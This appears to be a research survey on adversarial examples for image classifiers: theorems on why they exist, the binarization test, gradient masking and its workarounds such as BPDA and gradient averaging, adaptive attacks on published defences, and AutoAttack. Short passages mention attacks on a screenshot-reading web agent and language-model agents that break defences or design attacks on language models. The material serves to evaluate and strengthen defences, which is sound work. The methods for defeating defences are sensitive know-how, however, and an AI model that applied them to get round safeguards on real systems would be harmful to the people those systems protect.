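On a unit half-sphere, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, or 0.036 in 784 dimensions and 0.018 in 3,072. The distance to the equator depends on one coordinate, so nearly all points lie within 0.1 of it in both cases. But the pole is about 1.57 away in any number of dimensions. Safe points therefore always exist, and the theorem can only apply to most points.

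Diochnos and colleagues use the same kind of argument for the error-region definition, but expand the set of errors instead. Their inputs are strings of n random bits, and distance is the number of flipped bits. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings. The set of errors grows most slowly if it consists of the strings with the fewest ones, whose counts are at least 2.33 standard deviations below the average. One standard deviation is √n/2 bits. Even then, half of all strings are within about 1.17√n flips of an error, and 99% are within 2.34√n. With 10,000 bits, these distances are 117 and 234 flips. The argument applies only to classifiers that make some errors.

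### What the data must look like

The sphere bound is useful only if V_c is not too large. In 784 dimensions, with ε = 0.1, it guarantees nothing once V_c exceeds 80. For real images, V_c can be far larger. Images scaled to norm 1 with non-negative pixel values all lie within a fraction 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the sphere. V_c is then at least 2⁷⁸⁴, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 1.18, which means turning the image vector by 67 degrees.

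Shafahi and colleagues regard a cube, with each pixel between 0 and 1, as the more realistic setting. Their printed formula for the cube contains a typo, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the probability is at least

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U_c is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform spread over the cube. With ten classes that fill the cube evenly, U_c is 10, and at least 93% of a class is mislabelled or within a distance of 1 of another label. The cube's diagonal is 28 in 784 dimensions and 55 in 3,072, so a distance of 1 is short.

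The same formula holds for the ℓ∞ norm, but it is almost useless there. At the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, it gives a negative number. A classifier that uses only one pixel shows that a better proof wouldn't help much. Suppose it outputs A when the first pixel is below 0.5 and B otherwise, and the images of class A are spread evenly over its half of the cube. An attacker who can change that pixel by up to 8/255 can flip only about 6% of class A, regardless of the number of dimensions.

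Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, remove the condition on density by counting all possible images instead of drawing them from a data distribution. Their theorem covers every non-empty class that contains at most half of all images, so it leaves out at most one class. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, it implies that fewer than 2.3% of the images in such a class keep their label under every change to 584 of the 150,528 colour values. They also prove that this limit is close to the best possible, using a classifier that only checks whether an image's total brightness is above half the maximum.

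Nearly all of the images that Dai and Gifford count look like random static, so the theorem could hold even if every natural photograph were an exception. Dai and Gifford point out that the theorem also applies to a person who sorts images into classes. A change large enough to alter a person's answer may well alter the true label, in which case a classifier that changes its answer to match has made no mistake.

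Shafahi and colleagues list several ways a classifier might resist attack in practice despite their theorems. Images may lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the cube, which would make their density extremely high or even infinite. A classifier may answer "don't know" over most of the space, although an attacker could then push images into that region. Adversarial examples may also exist but be too hard to compute.

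"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" concludes that its title question is ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness that no classifier can beat, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. Nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, so nobody can calculate the limit for them. The paper suggests that the limit for complex images may be far worse than people would expect.

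### More pixels without more information

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether dimension matters by itself. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions by b² but adds no information. They proved that every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at an ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least p if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable at bε with probability at least p. Each image's norm also grows by a factor of b, so the size of the perturbation relative to the image is unchanged.

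With ordinary training, classifiers of the enlarged digits were much easier to fool. With adversarial training, the distance needed to fool them doubled each time the side length doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The extra weakness therefore came from the ordinary training method, not from a limit in the data.

In a second comparison, Shafahi and colleagues held the dimension almost constant. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 dimensions and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety within each CIFAR-10 class, which spreads the images more widely and lowers U_c. This is plausible, but they did not measure U_c, and they tested particular trained networks rather than all classifiers.

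### Random networks are nearly linear

Another group of theorems attributes small adversarial perturbations to the network. For example, a linear classifier might label an input x by the sign of the score f(x) = w·x, where w has length 1 and a random direction. Moving x along w changes the score fastest, by 1 per unit of distance, so the nearest change of sign is |f(x)| away. A random direction in n dimensions has little overlap with x, so the score is typically only about ‖x‖/√n in size, and the distance is the same. If the entries of x are about 1 in size, ‖x‖ is about √n and the distance is about 1, compared with a norm of about 28 in 784 dimensions or 55 in 3,072.

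Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, show that random networks behave almost the same way. Their network has k hidden units with random weight vectors w_i of length about 1 and random signs a_i:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ a_i · ψ(w_i·x)

Here ψ is the activation function, such as a ReLU. For a smooth ψ and an input of norm √n, three things hold with high probability:

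- The score is about 1 in size.
- Its gradient has a length of about 1.
- The gradient changes by at most about 1/√n per unit of distance, apart from logarithmic factors.

The last of these makes the network nearly linear over short distances. For example, if the constants are 1, n = 784, the score is 2 and the gradient has length 1, then a step of length t against the gradient lowers the score by at least t − t²/56. The second term allows for the worst possible curvature. A step of 2.1 lowers the score by at least 2.02, making it negative, while a perfectly linear function would need a step of just over 2. A single gradient step is enough because the score is small and the gradient is large enough and barely changes along the way.

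The ReLU needs a separate argument because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first result of this kind without showing that the gradient stays nearly constant. They showed that for an input of norm √n, the score is at most about √(ln n) and a short move switches off only a few active units. The gradient's norm therefore stays above a fixed constant throughout a ball of radius about √(ln n), so an attack that follows the gradient continuously must change the score's sign before leaving the ball.

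*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended these results to deeper networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. Montanari and Wu only needed to prove that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, because the attack uses no other direction.

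| Theorem | Networks with random weights | How often it holds | Attack that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, each layer much narrower than the one before | most inputs, for most networks | many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, width less than exponential in n; for ReLU also well above n | high probability for a fixed input | one gradient step |
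| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth, no layer exponentially wider than another | high probability for a fixed input | one gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | fixed depth, any width that grows with n, most activations | probability approaching 1 for a fixed input | one gradient step |

In all four theorems, the input is fixed before the weights are drawn at random. Daniely and Schacham average over inputs and networks to get from a result about most networks for a fixed input to one about most inputs. If the attack fails for each input on at most 1% of networks, then at most 10% of networks can have failures on more than 10% of inputs. Even a typical network may therefore have some inputs that no small change can flip.

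These theorems use the prediction-change definition, which ignores the true label, because a random network has learned nothing. But they need almost no assumptions about the data. Daniely and Schacham stress that their result holds even where some other classifier would be robust. They consider this the interesting case because people solve the same tasks without being fooled.

### How much this explains about trained networks

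The proofs apply to very large networks. Ignoring constants, Bartlett and colleagues require the narrowest layer to be wider than the logarithm of the widest layer's width, raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers. If the widest layer has 1,000 units and there is one hidden layer, the required width is about 10²⁰¹. They did not try to find the smallest width that works, so near-linearity may well appear at much smaller widths, but the theorem does not establish it for any network that someone could build.

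Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function if it is deep enough, with depth growing as a power of n. Such a network has no adversarial examples, for the same reason that a classifier that always gives the same answer has none.

These theorems leave open whether training preserves near-linearity. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to a norm of 28 and attacked 1,000 of them by gradient descent. For most images, the attack found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units, somewhat more than the 1 that the linear estimate suggests. Montanari and Wu mention another group's theorem about trained two-layer networks, but it covers training sets of at most about √n examples, where n is the input dimension. For MNIST, that would be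 28 images.

Bubeck and colleagues note that adversarial training produces networks that partly resist one-step attacks but remain vulnerable to attacks with many steps. These networks are therefore not nearly linear out to the decision boundary, because if they were, one step would work as well as many.

### Existence without a way to find the example

Montanari and Wu observe that the isoperimetric argument explains why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why they are so easy to find. The argument shows that a point with another label is close by, but not in which direction. Guessing the direction does not work. For example, if a point on the sphere in 784 dimensions is 0.05 from a boundary at the equator, a random step of length 0.1 is twice the distance to the boundary, but it typically moves the point only about 0.004 towards or away from it.

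Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, accepts this limitation in exchange for a shorter proof that covers more kinds of network. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of an image. In the simplest version of the theorem, the first layer is random and every activation function is odd, meaning that ψ(−t) = −ψ(t). The proof then has three steps:

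1. Rotating the input does not change the distribution of the network's output, because the first layer has no preferred direction. A fixed input therefore behaves like a randomly rotated one.
2. Reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the score. Each sign therefore covers half of the rotated versions, apart from any with a score of 0.
3. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations shows that nearly all rotated versions lie close to one with the opposite sign.

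With high probability over a network's random weights, a given input has a nearby point that the network labels differently. Daniely states that the proof gives no algorithm for finding this point, so an attack could still miss it.

The guarantee is also weak for ordinary images. For a fully connected first layer, an input with the other label lies within 13·‖x‖/√(n − 2) with a probability of 99%. In 784 dimensions, that distance is almost half the norm of the input. For a convolutional layer, n is replaced by the number of values at each position. A colour photograph has three, which makes the distance 13 times the norm of the input, too large to be informative. The theorem is therefore useful only for inputs with many values per position.

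*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) presents a general theory that separates whether a small perturbation exists from whether an attack finds it. One part describes how much of the data lies within a given distance of the decision boundary, and how that share grows with the distance. Another describes whether a particular attack reaches the boundary, given the information it can observe along its path. Huang describes the theory as structural rather than algorithmic, and it does not supply a better attack.

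### Testing the role of dimension on real images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked in June 2026 whether real images meet the density condition of the cube theorem. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images from ten AI image generators. For each class, they estimated the volume of a box around its images and expressed it as exp(−λn). For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. The classes therefore fill a share of the space that shrinks at least exponentially as n grows.

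This makes the cube bound uninformative. The density U_c must be at least exp(λn), so the bound guarantees something only if the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about λ/π. For the seeds at the lowest resolution, this threshold is 0.25, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image into the same grey square.

The volumes are probably too small, because a box around a sample can miss parts of the class. The researchers had only 300 original photographs per type of seed and made about 30,000 versions of them by rotating, cropping and similar edits. But the conclusion has a wide margin for error. Their attacks succeeded with mean squared changes below 0.001, and λ would have to be below about 0.003 for the bound to apply to changes that small.

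Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this way. The classes must also lie far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images.

To measure how rising resolution affects attacks, they then shrank the same images to four sizes, trained 16 models for each size and dataset, and attacked the models with a version of PGD that looks for small changes. The table shows how large a change was enough to flip 90% of the correctly classified images on the most robust model. The change per value is a root mean square on the 0 to 255 scale, and both columns are converted from their mean squared errors.

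| Images | Change per value, 64×64 | Change per value, 400×400 | ℓ2 distance, 64×64 | ℓ2 distance, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension increases. This is true if the perturbation is measured by the change per value, which is closer to what a viewer would notice. But the total ℓ2 distance increased with dimension on all three datasets, so an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget would have found the larger images harder to attack.

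The measured ℓ2 distance grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 with resolution, which neither of two simple models explains by itself. If the networks behaved like random linear functions, the distance would stay about the same at every resolution. If the larger images were copies of the smaller ones with repeated pixels, the distance for the best classifier would grow by a factor of 6.25, in proportion to the side length. PGD may also have overestimated the measured distances.

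The same paper extends the cube theorem to targeted attacks. If every class occupies at least a tenth of the cube, reaching a particular class adds at most about 0.86 to the ℓ2 distance, regardless of dimension. This theorem depends on the same density condition that the images violated. In the experiments, targeted attacks on the seed images needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at the lowest resolution and 2.25 times at the highest. On the AI-generated images, the ratio fell at first but ended higher than it began. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of dimension comes from geometry, the structure of real images or the design of neural networks.

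## Thirteen defences and a test with planted adversarial examples

Most image classifiers are too large for a complete verifier to check, so a failed attack could mean that the network is robust or that the attack is weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed testing the attack by changing the network so that an adversarial example must exist within the perturbation budget, then checking whether the attack finds one. They applied this "binarization test" to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of those evaluations failed.

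### How to plant an adversarial example

The test keeps every layer of the network except the last. The layers it keeps turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer normally turns those into logits. For each test image, the usual procedure is:

1. Draw 999 random points inside the budget, staying at least 5% short of its edge. Label them, and the original image, 0.
2. Draw one random corner of the budget, where every colour value has changed by exactly ε. Label it 1.
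3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups by their features. If it can't get every point right, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new two-class network.

The new network gives the original image one label and the planted corner the other, so the corner is an adversarial example. The attack succeeds if it finds the corner or any other allowed input with the same label as the corner. Its score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 95%.

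Suppose the input is two numbers, each of which may change by up to 0.1, and the features are the two changes. The planted corner is (0.1, 0.1), where the changes add up to 0.2. At the inner points the sum is at most 0.19, so the new layer can output 1 whenever the sum exceeds 0.19. PGD increases both numbers and soon reaches the corner.

If the network first rounds each change to the nearest 0.01, the corner is still an adversarial example, but a tiny change to the input no longer affects the output. The gradient is 0, so PGD stays where it started and fails the test. The original network contains the same rounding, so PGD's failure on it would not be evidence of robustness.

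### A random search as a control

An attack can also pass because the test is too easy. In the two-number example without rounding, a random allowed point has a 1 in 800 chance of getting label 1, so 400 random points include at least one success 39% of the time. Raising the threshold from 0.19 to 0.199 cuts the 39% to 0.5%, while PGD still reaches the corner.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore place the decision boundary very close to the planted point and run a random search of 400 points alongside the attack. If the attack does no better than the random search, its score means little. A test can also be so hard that even a good attack fails, so they recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that the random search still does much worse.

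One of the thirteen defences had a robust accuracy of 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and 0.71% under a third attack, which looks for the smallest change. As the boundary moved closer to the planted point, making the test harder, the first two attacks and the random search succeeded less often, but the third still succeeded every time.

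### Defences that reject suspicious inputs

Some defences add a detector, a second program that rejects inputs it classifies as adversarial. An attack then has to change the label and get past the detector. For these defences, the regular test redraws the planted point until the detector accepts it.

This test alone isn't enough. The detector was built for a different classification task and may reject almost nothing in the new one, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The inverted test therefore plants a point that the detector rejects, and the attack must find an input that has label 1 and triggers the detector. An attack has to pass both tests, which is difficult unless it takes the detector into account.

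### Eleven failures and two false passes

Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defences whose evaluations failed. No one had published a successful attack on the remaining two, so Zimmermann and colleagues looked for the flaw in each evaluation and built a better attack.

| Defence | Flaw in the original evaluation | Test score, original attack | Test score, new attack | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, new |
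|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues, 2021 | parts of the network kept changing during the attack | 4% | 100% | 60.15% | 1% or less |
| Yang and colleagues, 2020 | the attack ignored the detector | 26% regular, 63% inverted | 99% | 99% | below 12% |

The original evaluations of the remaining two defences passed the test, although both had greatly overstated robustness. One used a sound attack but pushed each image away from the label the network had predicted instead of the true label, so it corrected the network's mistake on some misclassified images. The test can't detect this error because the new network classifies every original image correctly, so the predicted and true labels are always the same.

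The other false pass was feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training. The random search succeeded on more than 75% of images against this defence, even with 9,999 inner points, so the test was too easy to be informative. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) had already found signs of misleading gradients in it.

All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, and the test detected 85% of them. Most of the defences were already known to be broken, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many published evaluations are flawed. The sample also included no sound evaluation of a robust network, so it doesn't show how often the test would reject one.

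If an attack fails the test, its failures on the original network are not evidence of robustness. The defence may still work, and any adversarial examples the attack found are still real. Four of the improved attacks failed the test too, even though they had broken their defences. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that even stronger attacks exist against those four defences.

Passing the test shows only that the attack can find planted examples on a modified network. The modification replaces the original last layer, so the test could miss a problem that arises there, such as the very large logits seen with defensive distillation. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore rescale the new layer to match the original range of logits.

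### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is the loss of useful gradients, and it made defensive distillation look robust. Carlini and colleagues note that it can stop an optimisation-based attack without reducing the number of adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They found three causes of masking and a way around each.

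| Type of gradient | Cause | How to attack anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | a step with no usable slope, or numerical errors | run the real network forwards, but use a smooth substitute for that step when computing gradients |
| Stochastic | random choices in the network or its input | average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | a very long chain of computations | rewrite the input in terms of another variable, so that gradients don't have to pass through the chain |

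The rounding in the two-number example produces shattered gradients. The attacker can overcome this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker rounds as usual when computing the output, but computes the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. The gradient then points towards the corner.

Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is 0 almost everywhere. The defence's designers built a special attack for these rows and reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, replacing each step from 0 to 1 with a ramp when computing gradients, and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

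The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The better attack reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. The designers had trained the network against their own weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy against the strongest attack they tested, and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0.0% by averaging gradients over the random choices, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

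"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and their reported robustness held up.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking:

- One large step succeeds more often than many small ones.
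- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the change doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients don't.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

One of these signs appeared in the original paper on thermometer encoding. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which used far more information, only reduced it to 80%.

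Researchers then treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list misses some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had also warned that the list might be incomplete.

Gradient masking can occur even in networks that weren't designed to resist attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary classifiers of marks on ballot papers. The networks' probabilities were often so close to 0 and 1 that they rounded to exactly those values, and a modified loss avoided the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) finds that TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, also sometimes masks gradients and makes a network look more robust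 than it is.

### Six failures and their indicators

Where the binarization test shows that an attack is weak, the indicators from Pintor and colleagues help to find out why. A program watches the attack as it runs and looks for six kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the program checks | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | the gradient is 0, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
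| Noisy gradients | the loss varies by 10% or more among points extremely close to the image | average over random draws |
| Discarded success | the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a different point | return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | the best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | more steps or a different step size |
| Attack on a substitute | the result fools a simplified copy but not the defended network | attack the whole defence |
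| Dead end | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | change the objective |

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences, using 100 images for each, and applied the fixes.

| Defence | Indicators raised by the original evaluation | Robust accuracy, original | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | shattered gradients, dead end | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | noisy gradients, discarded success, unfinished search, dead end | 67% | 9% |
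| Random input transformations | noisy gradients, discarded success, unfinished search | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | unfinished search, dead end | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | unfinished search, dead end | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | shattered gradients, attack on a substitute | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | unfinished search, dead end | 75% | 3% |

Some repairs were trivial, such as increasing the number of steps in the ensemble diversity evaluation from 10 to 100, which lowered robust accuracy from 48% to 0%. Other repairs need human judgement. Pintor and colleagues say that choosing a better objective, or building an attack that covers every part of a defence, is hard to automate.

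Two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network, triggered no indicators. But the evaluations of six other published robust models all triggered the dead-end indicator, on between two and ten of the ten images checked. Pintor and colleagues conclude that these six evaluations are unreliable. That may be too strong, because an attack can get stuck far outside the budget for reasons that don't matter close to the image, and they did not present a better attack on any of the six models.

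### Attacks adapted to one defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack against it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measures how much this knowledge helps an attacker against an AI agent that reads screenshots of web-shop pages. The agent's accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know that its software would compress each screenshot as a JPEG, and 8.3% when the attacker did. The figures are rough because the test used only 60 pages, but the difference is much larger than the uncertainty.

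By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Zimmermann and colleagues later included six of these defences in their own set of thirteen.

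The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to 0. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the loss jumps, as the designers intended, and the gradient is accurate only over a very small distance. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which revealed the overall slope. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

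For another defence, The Odds Are Odd, the problem was the attack objective. This defence adds random noise to an input and rejects it if the logits change in an unusual way. It detects PGD's inputs because they make the network far more confident than ordinary images do, and the Carlini–Wagner attack's inputs because they lie just across the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy could therefore return an input that the defence rejects.

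Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and searched for a small change to the input that would reproduce that image's logits. The detector's designers had claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught 17% of these, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, and the network misclassified every image.

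Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Results from language-model agents have since weakened that claim. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of real defences, plus 24 simplified versions written for teaching. One agent broke 75% of the simplified versions but only 13% of the real ones, and the best agent on real defences broke 21%. Those agents used models that are now well out of date. In 2026, *Claudini* reported that agents had designed new attacks on language models, and that these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

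### "Ensemble everything everywhere", 2024 to 2025

The same problems persist in a 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with a voting rule called CrossMax. Its designers reported high robust accuracy without adversarial training. They also showed that attacks with no limit on how much they could change the image produced recognisable features of the target class, which is common in robust networks.

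Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, ran the binarization test on the original attack, and it scored 60%. They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table shows accuracy on 100 images from each dataset at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
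| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws, adjusted steps and a margin-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from optimising images against the simpler copy without CrossMax, then testing them on the real defence. CrossMax had therefore made adversarial examples harder for the search to find but had not removed them.

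Zhang and colleagues write that AutoAttack reached 52% success on CIFAR-100 and that their own attack reached more than 85%. These figures include images that the network misclassified without any attack. If those images stay misclassified, the success rates among the images it originally got right are about 25% for AutoAttack and 79% for their attack.

The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug, and the table shows the corrected results. An attack that exceeds the budget can make a network look less robust than it is, unlike one that is too weak. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with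 a separate program.

### Diffusion models as a defence

Diffusion purification is a more widely studied defence. It adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The original version, DiffPure, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). *TARO* (2026) tested a version of DiffPure against DiffBreak, an attack from 2025, and found a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

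These two figures are not directly comparable. DiffBreak's low-frequency attack makes smooth changes designed to keep the image looking similar to the original, but it doesn't keep each colour value within a fixed distance of its original value. Some of the fall may therefore come from allowing different changes. But the earlier evaluations were also flawed. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of the literature, attributes their high figures to incorrect gradients through the diffusion model and too few random draws.

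BPDA doesn't solve the gradient problem here if the attacker treats the purifier as leaving the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation works for blurring and JPEG compression, which alter a clean image only slightly, but not for diffusion models, which alter it much more. An evaluation can therefore be weak even if it uses a well-known adaptive technique.

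Some defences do keep much of their accuracy under adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested such attacks on defences that compress and reconstruct an image with a neural network. The accuracy of one defence, Hyperprior, collapsed, but another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little. Attacks that used the second defence's true gradients were the strongest or close to it, as one would expect if it did not mask them. At a budget of 16/255, however, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, so the defence may mask its gradients when the changes to the image are larger.

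## AutoAttack, RobustBench and AttackBench: reporting robustness over a test set

Adapting an attack to one defence takes expert work, and results from attacks built for different defences are hard to compare. The usual alternative is AutoAttack, released in 2020, which runs a fixed set of four attacks in the same way on every network. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced it, recommends it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

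### The four attacks

| Attack | What it does | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size | 100 steps |
| APGD on the targeted DLR loss | the same search, aimed at one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
| FAB | looks for the smallest change that reaches a given wrong class | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
| Square Attack | random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients | 5,000 queries |

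If a dataset has more than ten classes, AutoAttack picks the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and AutoAttack's designers found that its loss usually stops rising after a few steps. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of a pixel's allowed range, and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last check and the highest loss found has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. The first check comes after 22% of the total steps and later checks follow at shorter intervals, so the search explores widely at first and then concentrates on the most promising area.

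### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Very large logits make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, as they did with defensive distillation. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this by dividing the margin by another difference between logits:

DLR = margin / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the margin is −1 and the DLR loss is −1/2. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the DLR loss unchanged, at −100/200, but reduces the probability of the second class from 0.24 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so cross-entropy has almost no gradient. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the DLR loss either, because its numerator and denominator are both differences between logits.

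The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 when the predicted label is correct and is positive only when it is wrong. It approaches 0 when the logit of one wrong class is close to that of the true class and the third-largest logit is well below both, so it steers the attack towards a single wrong class. The loss needs at least three classes. The targeted version needs at least four because its denominator uses the average of the third-largest and fourth-largest logits.

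One CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy had 79.67% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss. Dividing the network's logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD on cross-entropy far more effective against it.

They compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The table shows average robust accuracy.

| Search | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
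|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, best fixed step size | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The automatic step size lowered average accuracy by one or two percentage points, and switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by four or five. On individual networks, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. Xie and colleagues found that the margin loss had a smaller advantage over cross-entropy, probably because fewer of their networks masked gradients.

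### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose a network correctly classifies images 1 to 8 in a test set of ten. Attack A makes it misclassify images 1 to 3, and attack B makes it misclassify images 3 to 5.

| Attack | Images flipped | Success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3/8 = 37.5% | 5/10 = 50% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 3/8 = 37.5% | 5/10 = 50% |
| A and B together | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5/8 = 62.5% | 3/10 = 30% |

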